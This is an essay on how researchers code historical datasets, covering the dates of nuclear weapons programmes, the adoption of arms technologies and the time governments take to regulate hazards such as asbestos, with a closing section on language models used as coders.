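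Egypt shows the opposite problem. Jo and Gartzke code it as never having had a programme, because it failed to get the large reactors it needed to make plutonium. That is a sensible reading of "programme", but it makes Egypt look the same in the dataset as a country that never had any interest in the bomb. If Egypt failed because no one would sell it the reactors, it is a case that someone studying supply controls would want to find. Ariel Levite, whose 2002 list Jo and Gartzke compare with their own, coded Egypt as "tried but gave up".

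### Exploring, pursuing, acquiring

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide nuclear weapons development into three stages. A country is exploring once its leaders authorise a look at building nuclear weapons or link research to a defence agency that would run a weapons project. It is pursuing once it takes a further step towards getting them, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials or work on technology with no civilian use. It has acquired them once it sets off its first nuclear explosion or finishes a weapon.

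Jo and Gartzke code a country as either having a programme or not, with no exploring stage. Where the records are good enough, the programme starts when the country's top leader authorises it and ends when the top leader stops it. They code possession separately, and for undeclared powers they ask whether the components of a weapon were ready to assemble. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but didn't have components ready for quick assembly until 1988, so a coder who goes by the first explosion will put India among the nuclear powers 14 years earlier than Jo and Gartzke do.

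Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. The number of countries with nuclear latency is also 31, but that figure measures ability rather than interest. Jo and Gartzke count 21 programmes, so at least four of theirs must be something less than a programme in Bleek's chronology. An earlier posting of Bleek's summary, from June 2017, gives 16 programmes rather than 17.

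The rule about the top leader gives odd results when scientists and politicians disagree. In 1966 Indira Gandhi cancelled India's project to build a nuclear explosive, and Jo and Gartzke code no programme until Gandhi authorised a new one in 1972. But a group of scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Center went on developing explosives from 1967 to 1971 without official approval. Whether India had a programme in those years depends on whether a programme is defined by an official decision or by the work itself.

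For secretive countries, the start date may be when outsiders first noticed the programme. Jo and Gartzke think North Korea probably began a serious effort between 1980 and 1982, and they chose 1982 because South Korean intelligence first reported construction at the Yongbyon nuclear site that year. A country that hid its early work better would get a later start date and so appear to have built its bomb faster.

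### Abandoned programmes

Ten of Jo and Gartzke's 21 countries stopped before building a weapon: Germany, Japan, Sweden, Yugoslavia, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq, Argentina, Brazil and Romania. South Africa built weapons and then dismantled them. So about half the countries stopped. The reasons range from military defeat (Germany and Japan) to American guarantees of protection (South Korea), and only some of these cases count as restraint.

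India, Iran and Yugoslavia each stopped their nuclear programmes and later restarted them, which makes 24 programmes in 21 countries. A dataset with one start date and one end date per country can't record these restarts. Mattiacci and Jones argue that researchers should treat proliferation as a process that can go backwards as well as forwards, and they model a country's decisions separately in each phase.

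A yes-or-no code also hides how a programme changed while it was running. Jo and Gartzke code Sweden as having a weapons programme from 1946 to 1969, so it has the same value in 1955 and 1968. Jonter (2019) explains in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* that Sweden's leaders planned to acquire nuclear weapons early in the Cold War, but that by the 1960s the country was an international leader of the disarmament movement.

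Coders also have to decide whether outsiders can end a programme. The Council on Foreign Relations' timeline, *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*, now runs up to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Under Jo and Gartzke's rule, such strikes don't end a programme, because only the country's own leader can do that, but they might under a rule based on visible activity.

### Codes published with their reasons

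Many datasets give a date and a citation, but Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, publish an appendix with their coding rules, a synopsis of each country's history showing how they applied the rules, and a list of their sources. They argue that a country's chance of getting the bomb depends on the threats it faces, its strength and its allies. *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises their argument that weak states want nuclear weapons most but risk a preventive attack while building them, so they need a protector, which may force them to stop. To test this, Monteiro and Debs had to code each country's adversaries and which side any nuclear power would have taken.

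Monteiro and Debs used histories to judge which countries were adversaries, meaning those that the would-be nuclear state saw as direct threats serious enough to justify the bomb. They used a more mechanical procedure to decide which side each nuclear power was on. They searched an existing database for the latest international crisis in which the would-be nuclear state and an adversary were on opposite sides. If a nuclear power took part, they coded it as an ally of the side it was on. If none did, a superpower could still count as an ally, depending on its formal alliances and on which side welcomed its involvement. If there was no such crisis, they relied on formal alliances, and after those, on whether the superpower and the would-be nuclear state both expected and prepared for the superpower to help.

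For Algeria, whose nuclear programme is dated from 1983 to 1993, the rules select the 1975–76 crisis, when Morocco moved to take over Western Sahara. The United States was active in the crisis, Morocco liked its involvement and Algeria didn't, and the United States and Morocco had no formal alliance in 1993. The United States is therefore coded as Morocco's informal nuclear ally. The synopsis lets a reader follow every step and object, for example, that a crisis in 1975 is thin evidence for what the United States would have done in 1993. Without it, the reader would see only the final code.

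Their appendix also shows how they adjusted the rules to known cases. Formal alliances count for superpowers but not for other nuclear states. One reason they give is that Pakistan's agreement with the United States would otherwise make it an adversary of Iraq in 1991, which makes no sense. Adjusting the rules this way probably makes the codes more accurate, but it also means the rules are not entirely independent of the cases they classify, so new cases would test them better.

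Setting their dates beside Jo and Gartzke's shows where the two teams part:

| Country | Jo and Gartzke | Monteiro and Debs | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | no programme | 1983–93 | probably that Monteiro and Debs include exploration |
| Argentina | 1976–90 | 1968–90 | which event shows a military purpose |
| Australia | no programme | 1956–61 | whether Australia's effort was its own or part of Britain's |
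| Iraq | 1973–2002 | until 1991 | when the programme ended |

Some of this disagreement comes from definitions, since Monteiro and Debs set out to cover exploration as well as pursuit. Levite gives Algeria a third code, "still trying" as of 2002. The dispute over Iraq is about facts. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so Jo and Gartzke's end date adds 11 years in which Iraq was probably not developing nuclear weapons.

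Argentina is the most instructive case. Jo and Gartzke date its programme from 1976, when the military government put a navy captain in charge of the atomic energy commission, and they treat the secret uranium enrichment plant that followed as work on a weapon. They think Brazil expanded its nuclear programme in response. Monteiro and Debs date the programme from 1968, when Argentina opened a small plant for recovering plutonium, but they doubt that Argentina wanted a bomb. The secret plant enriched uranium to 20 percent, which would fit a plan for nuclear-powered submarines, while a weapon needs about 90 percent. In 1973 Argentina had turned down a German reactor offer that included enrichment technology and chosen a Canadian one. Monteiro and Debs found little or no evidence that Argentina saw Brazil as a threat, and they note that the two countries coordinated their nuclear policies as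 early as the mid-1960s.

Both teams cite the same book on the case, Mitchell Reiss's *Bridled Ambition*, but they give different start dates for the programme and take opposite views of the rivalry. They agree that the programme ended with the declaration of November 1990.

Monteiro and Debs may also have been influenced by knowing that Argentina never built a bomb. The reactor choice of 1973 is good evidence against this, because it predates the outcome by 17 years. Debs and Monteiro's later book, *Nuclear Politics* (2016), also has an appendix of coding rules.

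Publishing the reasoning also makes errors easier to find. Jo and Gartzke's heading for Yugoslavia gives 1948 as the start of its first programme, but the paragraph underneath says they code 1953, the date of an official document that names atomic weapons as a goal. Anyone who copied the headings into a spreadsheet would add five years to Yugoslavia's programme.

### Do the findings survive recoding?

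Most statistical work on proliferation uses hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country without a programme will start one in a given year, and how that chance changes with threats, wealth or alliances. Jo and Gartzke's data on nuclear capability have 8,278 country-years, but their list has only 24 programme starts. Moving or deleting three of those starts changes an eighth of the events the model is fitted to.

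The effect can be large if a cause changes at about the same time as the start date. Suppose a researcher tests whether countries start programmes because a rival has one. Under Jo and Gartzke's codes, Argentina starts in 1976 and Brazil in 1978, which supports the idea. Under Monteiro and Debs's codes, the two countries aren't rivals over nuclear weapons, so the pair offers no support. Iraq starts in 1973 and Iran in 1974. If the rule had dated programmes from the first work that could only serve a weapon, Iraq's date would probably be later, and Iraq might appear to have followed Iran.

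Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, made five criticisms of research on the spread of nuclear weapons. The first was that the start and finish dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, but researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under other plausible dates. They also argued that the studies left out prestige and the power of bureaucracies, and used poor measures of things such as the strength of the non-proliferation regime. In their view, researchers often chose datasets for convenience, some findings were already well known, and some studies overlooked facts that policymakers need.

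Montgomery and Sagan recommend studying outliers closely. One of their examples is the 1999 Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. A researcher asking whether nuclear weapons prevent war has very few pairs of nuclear rivals to study, so it matters a great deal whether a ready-made dataset includes this war and how the war is classified.

Researchers kept using the old measures. Introducing a special issue of a journal on nuclear weapons in 2014, Gartzke and Kroenig wrote that most of the contributors used, or improved on, the data of Singh and Way or Jo and Gartzke. Some of the codes had already been used at a US government laboratory, where Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011), in *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation*, built a model to predict which countries would seek the bomb. They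 tested it by "back-casting" (predicting past years from the data for those years) and took Singh and Way's categories as the "truth". They found that social and technical factors together predicted better than either alone. That may well be right, but a model scores higher on this test when it reproduces Singh and Way's mistakes.

Bleek's chronology is the most direct answer to Montgomery and Sagan's complaint about dates. Bleek gives reasons for the codes, lists plausible alternatives, and notes where other scholars differ, so anyone can rerun an analysis with different dates.

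*Learning to Predict Proliferation* studies how well American intelligence agencies forecast, between 1957 and 1966, which countries would seek nuclear weapons. A forecast counts as correct if it gave more than even odds to something that happened, or less than even odds to something that didn't, so the result depends on whose coding of events is used. The main analysis uses Singh and Way's coding, and the online appendix repeats it with Bleek's. The Singh and Way figures below are sums of the appendix's separate counts.

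| Codes used | Correct, 1957–58 | Correct, 1960–66 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way | 48.8% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| Bleek | 48.9% | 82.7% | 75.3% |

The main finding, that forecasts improved sharply around 1960, holds with either dataset. The improvement is about 38 points with one and 34 with the other.

This is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy. Many of the forecasts are about countries such as Portugal, Denmark and Hungary, which have no weapons programme in any of these datasets, so these forecasts get the same score whichever dataset is used. The test also mostly covers whether a country would seek weapons within ten years, so shifting a start date by two or three years often makes no difference. A hazard model is sensitive to such shifts because it relies on the exact years of a couple of dozen events. Montgomery and Sagan's criticism therefore still applies to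 the studies it was aimed at, unless they report the same kind of check.

### Who had which weapon, and when

Few countries have nuclear weapons, and much about them is secret. Most other weapons spread more widely and openly. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) tracks that spread for the Correlates of War project, which has long supplied political scientists with data on wars and alliances. The unit of analysis is a technology in a country in a given year, so one observation might record whether the French army used breech-loading artillery in 1880.

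Version 1.0, released in March 2025, covers 29 technologies in seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. The current version, 1.1, covers 31, according to Correlates of War's *Data Sets* page. The journal article that now accompanies the data, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), describes eight groups and includes ballistic missiles. Hariri and Wingender left missiles out of version 1.0 because they began the project to study how governments repress their own people, and governments rarely use missiles for that. The totals below are for version 1.0.

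A country "uses" a technology if its military or another branch of government is armed with it. Prototypes and samples from arms makers don't count. The country "adopts" the technology in the first year of use. Each cell has one of three values: 0 if the country hasn't adopted the technology, 1 if it uses it, and 9 if it has something better of the same kind. The 9 is a label, so averaging the column gives a meaningless result. The French army adopted effective breech-loading artillery in 1877 and guns that absorbed their own recoil in 1898, so its breech-loading column has 0 up to 1876, 1 from 1877 to 1897, and 9 from 1898. Germany adopted recoil-absorbing guns in 1904, so its adoption lag behind France is six years.

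These rules are easier for a coder to apply than "has a programme". The researchers record only whether a country had a weapon, not how many it had, because sources before the twentieth century seldom give quantities. They argue that this loses little information, since armies prefer uniform equipment and replace the old kind quickly. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years.

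The dataset draws on about 500 sources, including declassified intelligence reports, the sales registers of arms makers such as Colt and Krupp, yearbooks, and newspaper stories about arms deals. When its coders couldn't find the year a country adopted a weapon, they recorded the last year it was known not to have the weapon and the first year it was known to have it. They left the years between blank unless the country had already moved on to something better. Such intervals occur in 4.5 percent of the 5,320 country-technology pairs, and more than half of them are shorter than five years. Only 0.4 percent of the 473,309 cells are blank, mostly for Latin America in the nineteenth century.

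A few cells rest on assumptions instead of documents. Hariri and Wingender assume that by 1945 every state had machine guns and rifles with box magazines, and that every state that became independent after 1990 had assault rifles. They also assume that when a country breaks up, the part with the old capital keeps its technology, so they treat Czechia as a continuation of Czechoslovakia and look for separate evidence on Slovakia. The assumptions are reasonable, and because they are written down, users can remove the cells that depend on them.

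The breech-loading rifle shows what the finished data look like. A soldier could load it from the rear, so he could fire three to five times faster than with a muzzle-loader and reload while lying down. Prussia pioneered it, and at first only a few of Prussia's allies followed. After Prussian troops used it to beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, it spread quickly, and by 1870 only a few states still lacked it. On a graph, the share of states with the rifle follows a steep S-curve, rising slowly, then very fast, then levelling off near 100 percent. The curves for early tanks, jet fighters and recoil-absorbing artillery have the same shape but level off below 100 percent within 50 years, partly because these weapons cost much more than rifles.

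The number of adopters is not the number of developers, because many of these states bought their weapons and the dataset records only who used them. The dataset is better evidence on why weapons spread. Comparing countries with themselves over time, Hariri and Wingender found that a state adopted a weapon about three years sooner if a neighbour had done so within ten years of the weapon's first appearance, and about two and a half years sooner if the state was at war in those ten years. Richer states adopted sooner in general, but wealth made no clear difference in that comparison.

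The dataset can't show how often weapons fail to spread, because of how its rows were chosen. An improved version of an existing weapon qualified only if it was substantially better and had come into widespread use, so improvements that armies ignored or gave up are missing. Nuclear, chemical and naval weapons are missing too. The coding also doesn't record when a country gives up a weapon it had adopted. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and gave up everything except police small arms, but Hariri and Wingender ignore such reversals because they are rare. Someone studying restraint would have to know about Costa Rica already and correct the cells by hand.

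## Coding time to regulation: how long governments took to act

Time to regulation is the number of years between a stated starting event in a technology's history and its first binding rule. People who worry that AI is moving faster than the law often want this number from past cases. Scharre and Lamberth's table gives the year of each treaty, and Hariri and Wingender's data give the year when each army first had a weapon, but neither records how long governments waited before they made a rule. The coder has to choose both the starting event and the rule that counts as the first binding one, and either choice can change the result by decades.

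Researchers could measure the delay from a technology's invention, first sale, mass use, first warning or first accident. They could end it at a voluntary code, a national law, a treaty or the first enforcement of a law. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States passed its Air Commerce Act 23 years later, in 1926. Unified rules for international air travel came with the Chicago Convention of 1944, according to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025), which makes the delay 41 years. Counting from the first regular passenger services would shorten both figures.

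Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, is difficult to code because coders must decide what counts as a rule. According to *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth*, scientists wrote the first rulebook themselves, with government observers and ethicists taking part. Laboratories worldwide later adopted its containment procedures, so much of the industry was already following them when governments stepped in. A coder who counts voluntary codes will record a shorter delay than one who waits for a law. The US National Institutes of Health guidelines are harder to classify because a government agency issued them, but as a condition of its research funding.

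### Asbestos under twelve clocks

Asbestos is documented over a long enough period to measure time to regulation in several ways for one substance in one country. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with the opening of the Canadian mines in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. A French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work in 1906. In 1930 a British government study of 363 workers found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, updated them in 1969, and adopted a ban on all asbestos in 1998.

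| Clock starts at | Years to first dust rules, 1931 | Years to new rules, 1969 | Years to ban, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining begins, 1879 | 52 | 90 | 119 |
| Deane's warning, 1898 | 33 | 71 | 100 |
| French report of deaths, 1906 | 25 | 63 | 92 |
| Study of British workers, 1930 | 1 | 39 | 68 |

Time to regulation can be coded as anything from 1 year to 119 years. The one-year figure measures how quickly officials acted once they had a proper survey, while the 33-year figure also includes the time they took to commission one. The one-year figure is reasonable for studying whether governments respond to strong evidence, and the 33-year figure is better for studying whether they look for evidence.

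The 1931 asbestos rules were binding, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out users such as insulation workers, who faced greater risks. A coder who uses 1931 as the date of regulation is therefore recording a law that had little effect. By 1918, private insurers in the United States and Canada were already declining to cover asbestos workers.

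Asbestos also causes more than one disease. In 1960, researchers in South Africa published strong evidence linking it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Measured from that warning, the time to the first rule is minus 29 years. The 1969 limit took no account of cancer either, so it is a poor end point for measuring the delay. The simplest fix is to give each hazard its own row. For mesothelioma, the delay until the British ban was 38 years. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965, when experts widely accepted the evidence, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The ban came 28 years later.

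Measuring time to regulation from the point when proof of harm is complete makes governments look quick on the hazards whose effects take longest to appear. Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, so evidence about it reflects factory conditions from decades earlier. Companies could always reply that conditions had since improved, and nobody could show otherwise for another 20 to 40 years.

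Measuring time to regulation from the first warning risks hindsight bias. Bartrip argues in *Too little too late* that hindsight has dominated studies of the early history of asbestos. Deane named asbestos as one of four dusty trades then under observation, and a modern reader notices it because of what happened later. Official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. Gee and Greenberg reply, in effect, that officials never looked properly. A 1906 inquiry heard about a patient who had said that nine workmates from the same room were dead, and nobody checked his claim.

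They are probably right about the failure to check, but that doesn't settle the date. A fairer rule would let a coder pick the date without knowing the outcome, such as "the first official report that names an injury". The coder should also apply it to products that turned out to be safe. Even dates that seem straightforward need checking, because Gee and Greenberg's text puts the French ban in 1997, while their summary table puts it in 1998–99.

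### Who was stricter, year by year

The main systematic dataset on the timing of regulation compares Europe with the United States instead of measuring time from a starting event. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, asked which had been more precautionary, meaning which had regulated risks earlier and more strictly. The political scientist David Vogel had argued that the United States was more precautionary until the 1980s and that Europe then overtook it. Much of the earlier evidence came from single sectors or prominent disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food.

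To avoid relying on famous cases, Hammitt and colleagues collected 403 lists of risks, with 11,992 entries in total, from studies of public attitudes and risk-ranking exercises published since 1970. They removed entries about other parts of the world and merged duplicates, so that "policework" and "being a policeman" became "police work". Building this list took a postdoctoral researcher and six part-time assistants about a year. They then drew 100 risks at random from the 2,878 that remained.

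A risk could get onto this list because somebody had worried about it, whether or not any government had acted. Hammitt and colleagues found no regulation on either side of the Atlantic for 12 of the 100 risks, and hand-picked collections rarely include such cases. But about 70 percent of the regional entries concerned only the United States, and the researchers searched only sources in English. The unit of analysis is a risk, not a technology, so the list includes burglary as well as nuclear power.

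Two of the researchers, Kall and Zhou, scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. A year got +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if they were equally strict or the coder couldn't tell. The scores also reflect which side acted first. If the United States regulated a risk in 1975 and Europe matched its rules in 1985, the risk would score −1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, an average of −0.29.

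Several of the scoring rules affect what the numbers mean:

- The date is the year of enactment, and compliance doesn't count. A law that nobody enforced scores the same as one that inspectors applied every day.
- "Europe" means the European Union's rules or those of the strictest western European country the researchers could find. American states count too if they acted earlier or more strictly than Washington. The contest is therefore between front-runners, and it says little about the average European or American.
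- A slightly stricter rule gets the same point as a much stricter one.
- When rules are hard to compare, the default is a tie. The United States let ozone levels exceed its limit once a year, while the EU allowed 26 exceedances of a tighter limit, and it isn't obvious which is stricter.

Each score also has a confidence weight from 0 to 3, so that guesses count for less. A score of zero can mean either "equal" or "unknown", but Hammitt and colleagues recorded missing information separately, so a user can tell the two apart.

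Kall and Zhou worked independently and then agreed on a consensus score. Their separate results both show little change until about 1990 and a slight drift towards Europe afterwards. But one coder's scores averaged 0.10 higher than the other's with the confidence weights and 0.11 higher without them. Much of the unweighted gap came from cases the scoring rules didn't settle, in which the coders knew the American rule well and believed a European one existed but had little information about it. One coder scored these as ties, and the other scored the United States as stricter.

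That gap is about as big as the main finding, which is that the average moved towards Europe between the first five years and the last five, by 0.06 with the confidence weights and 0.12 without them. A constant difference between coders would cancel out in this comparison, but this one may not be constant. European rules from the 1970s were harder to find than later ones, and the habit of scoring those cases for the United States would exaggerate its early lead. The weights reduce this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller figure. Hammitt and colleagues compare the coders' averages but don't report kappa or alpha, so a reader can't tell how often the two coders agreed on a particular risk.

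| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33, including the 12 with no rules found |
| One side stricter throughout | 20 (Europe 11, United States 9) |
| Shift towards Europe | 21, including 5 complete reversals |
| Shift towards the United States | 14, including 1 complete reversal |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Across all risks and years, the average score was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them, on a scale from −1 to +1. Neither average differs significantly from zero.

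The dataset later became a chapter in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), and Vogel published a rival book the next year. An essay in The Regulatory Review gives the account Vogel favours, that American standards were generally stricter from 1960 to 1990, including those for car emissions and new drugs, and that European standards have generally been stricter since. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) point out that only 5 percent of their sample made that complete switch, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 11 percent.

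Vogel answered that the claim concerned important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues judged that business had caused at least 80 of the 100 risks in the sample, directly or indirectly. All five reversals were among them, so the share of reversals rises only to 6 percent. The dispute over importance is still open. Wiener and colleagues name tobacco and fine-particle pollution as two of the deadliest risks, and the United States has been more precautionary on both since 1990. But those examples are hand-picked too, and neither side has coded importance for the whole list.

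The two books reached the same conclusion on nearly every case that both studied, including beef hormones, genetically modified food and chemicals. The exception was mad cow disease, where Vogel left out the strict American rules on blood donation on the grounds that business hadn't caused that risk. The books differ mainly in which cases they include.

These scores don't measure time to regulation. Hammitt and colleagues say they did not try to date when awareness of each risk began, so they can't tell whether either side acted early relative to the evidence. The scores can show that Europe trailed the United States by ten years on some risk, but not whether the United States had waited five years or fifty. They also begin in 1970, so an asbestos rule from 1931 would appear as already in place. Adding even a rough first-warning date to each of the 100 risks would probably give a better idea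 of typical delay than any set of famous cases, because the sample is random. By 2013, Wiener and colleagues were studying a smaller sample of 30 risks in more depth.

### Collections chosen for their endings

Gee and Greenberg's history is one of 14 in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. The agency picked well-known hazards whose effects were clear enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. It asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, how regulators responded, what the action or inaction cost, and what others could learn. The first two answers give the dates needed to calculate how long regulators took to act.

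All 14 cases in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* are "false negatives", hazards that governments and others treated as harmless until evidence of damage emerged. Their median delay would therefore measure only how long governments take when they act too late. If a government had acted promptly on a warning, there would probably have been no disaster to write a chapter about. The European Environment Agency does mention some quicker action. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, from aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe. Yet halocarbons, the group of chemicals that includes CFCs, still have a chapter in the report.

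Many of the writers had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about halocarbons, discovered the hole in the ozone layer, and Greenberg helped set up the first register of asbestos-related mesothelioma. They know documents that an outsider would miss, but they may also have strong views about when others should have listened, which is the date a coder most wants from them. The histories are good evidence that a government can ignore a clear warning for decades, and of how this happens, but not of how often.

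While preparing its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but found none convincing enough to include. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the literature and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overreaction. Hansen and Tickner revisited the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume, published in 2013. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk wasn't there.

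| Code | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four cases are the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food to kill germs, and the response to a corn disease in 1971. Two of them hardly count as regulating a technology. The swine flu case was a vaccination campaign, and in the corn case the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted.

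The swine flu case shows that a short delay isn't necessarily a good result. Soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in late January 1976, and by 24 March President Ford had decided to vaccinate the whole country. That took about two months, compared with 33 years for asbestos. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some developed a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, so even a correct "false positive" code doesn't show that anyone was careless.

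Some products, such as irradiated food, need approval before anyone may sell them. The rule therefore comes before the product, and the relevant delay is the time to permission. American regulators allowed irradiated bacon in 1963, withdrew permission in 1968 after animal studies had found adverse effects, and allowed irradiated spices in 1983. Putting such products in the same column as asbestos would make regulation look much faster than it was for goods that anyone could sell until a government objected.

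The share of false alarms depends on how the coder counts the undecided cases. The four false positives are 5 percent of all 88 cases, and 13 percent of the 32 coded as either a real risk or a false positive. If every undecided alarm proved false, the share would be 41 percent of the 88. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but objected that the team had used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". The codes can also overlap. Nuclear power is coded as "only part of the risk", but a footnote says it would also fit "no regulation", because the American halt to new reactors was never a formal ban. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they print the code for each case so that others can try.

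Their broader conclusion, that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, would require a random sample of warnings, including forgotten ones, but nobody drew one. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, several by critics of regulation, and the 14 late lessons came from an agency looking for well-known hazards. Comparing 4 with 14 or 88 therefore doesn't show how often governments act too soon or too late.

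### Technologies that are still waiting

A list of delays usually leaves out technologies that no government has regulated yet, because they have no end date. This makes governments look faster than they are. Statisticians call these incomplete durations censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened. A case with 40 years and no rule is still useful data, because its time to regulation is more than 40 years.

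In a hypothetical set of five technologies, governments regulated three after 4, 10 and 25 years. The other two were still unregulated when a researcher last checked, at 15 and 40 years. Dropping those two gives a median of 10 years, which is too low. Treating them as regulated on the day of the check gives a median of 15 years, which is also too low.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each technology for as long as the researcher could observe it. At each year when a government regulates something, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining technologies that got through that year without a rule, and multiplies these shares together:

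S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every regulation up to year t

Here d is the number of technologies regulated in that year, n is the number still unregulated and under observation just before that year, and S(t) is the estimated share still unregulated after t years.

| Year | Event | Under observation just before | Share that gets through | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | regulated | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
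| 10 | regulated | 4 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 15 | observation ends | 3 | no change | 0.60 |
| 25 | regulated | 2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 40 | observation ends | 1 | no change | 0.30 |

The median is the first year when S(t) falls to 0.5 or below, which is year 25. The technology last seen at 15 years never lowers the estimate directly, but it still affects it. It counts among the technologies still unregulated after years 4 and 10 but is no longer counted by year 25, so the regulation that year removes one of two technologies instead of one of three.

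This estimate is fragile with only five cases. The median would fall to 16 if a government regulated the 15-year technology in year 16, but would still be 25 if that technology stayed unregulated past year 25. The true median for these five is therefore between 15 and 25 years, above the 10 found by dropping the unfinished cases. The curve also stops at 0.30, so it can't be used to estimate when, or whether, the remaining technologies get a rule.

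The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that technologies that drop out of observation have the same prospects as those that remain. That is reasonable if they drop out only because the researcher stopped looking, but not if companies abandoned them. An abandoned technology no longer needs regulating, and treating it as still waiting would inflate the estimated time to regulation. The coder should end observation at abandonment and record why, or treat abandonment as a separate outcome. Some technologies are harmless, so governments will never have a reason to regulate them. A researcher studying neglect should start the clock at a warning, which excludes technologies that nobody has warned about.

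Leaving unregulated cases out of a dataset distorts the delays for recent technologies most. Anything invented ten years ago that already has a rule must have got it within ten years, while an older technology can have a delay of 50 years. A graph of delays by date of invention will then slope downwards even if governments haven't become any quicker. Coders can easily fix this by recording "no rule yet" and the date of the last check.

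### Measuring the wait for AI rules

Newer datasets on AI also have problems with the choice of events and with unfinished cases. Failure-First, a project on the safety of AI systems that control robots and other machines, introduces a Governance Lag Index of 90 documented AI safety events in *How long does it take for a government to respond*. The index measures the time until a regulator gains the power to enforce standards, which is a stricter endpoint than an announcement. By this measure, the asbestos lag would still have ended in 1931, when inspectors gained the power to prosecute, although they rarely used it.

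Of the 90 events, 81 have no date for an enforceable rule. Failure-First describes this as "no governance", but these cases are censored, and how informative each one is depends on its age. Six years without an enforceable rule is evidence of slowness, but one month is hardly evidence of anything. A median of the nine finished cases would describe only the exceptions, and a Kaplan–Meier curve for all 90 might never fall to half, which would leave the median undefined. The events also aren't independent, because a single new law could supply the end date for dozens of them.

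*Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* measures how often governments act, rather than how long they take. In its hand-coded database of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, the rate for AI rises from 0.15 events a month before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards. This rate does not show how long any particular use of AI went without a rule, since ten new rules in a year could all concern chatbots while other uses remained unregulated.

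## Language models as coders

Hammitt and colleagues needed seven people and about a year to draw up their list of risks, before anyone scored them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the reading far cheaper. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, reports that several models can code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. The best low-cost models matched 97–99 percent of the reference codes, but Haman used only items on which three stronger models had all agreed, which probably left out the hardest ones.

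The model follows the same procedure as a human coder. The researcher gives it the codebook and the source text for one case at a time, and asks for a value from the codebook's fixed list and a passage that supports it. The researcher then compares the model's answers with codes that people assigned to some of the same cases. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend a codebook layout that suits both people and models. Each value gets a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what it includes and excludes, and examples of both. In their version of a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, a riot is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent, and a note assigns fights between students and police to a different category.

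In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, located the relevant provisions and proposed values. A researcher checked each value, and records flagged as low-confidence needed two researchers. The dataset keeps every provision word for word in its original language, so readers can audit the codes. But a researcher who checks a proposed code is not coding independently, because the proposal may sway their judgement.

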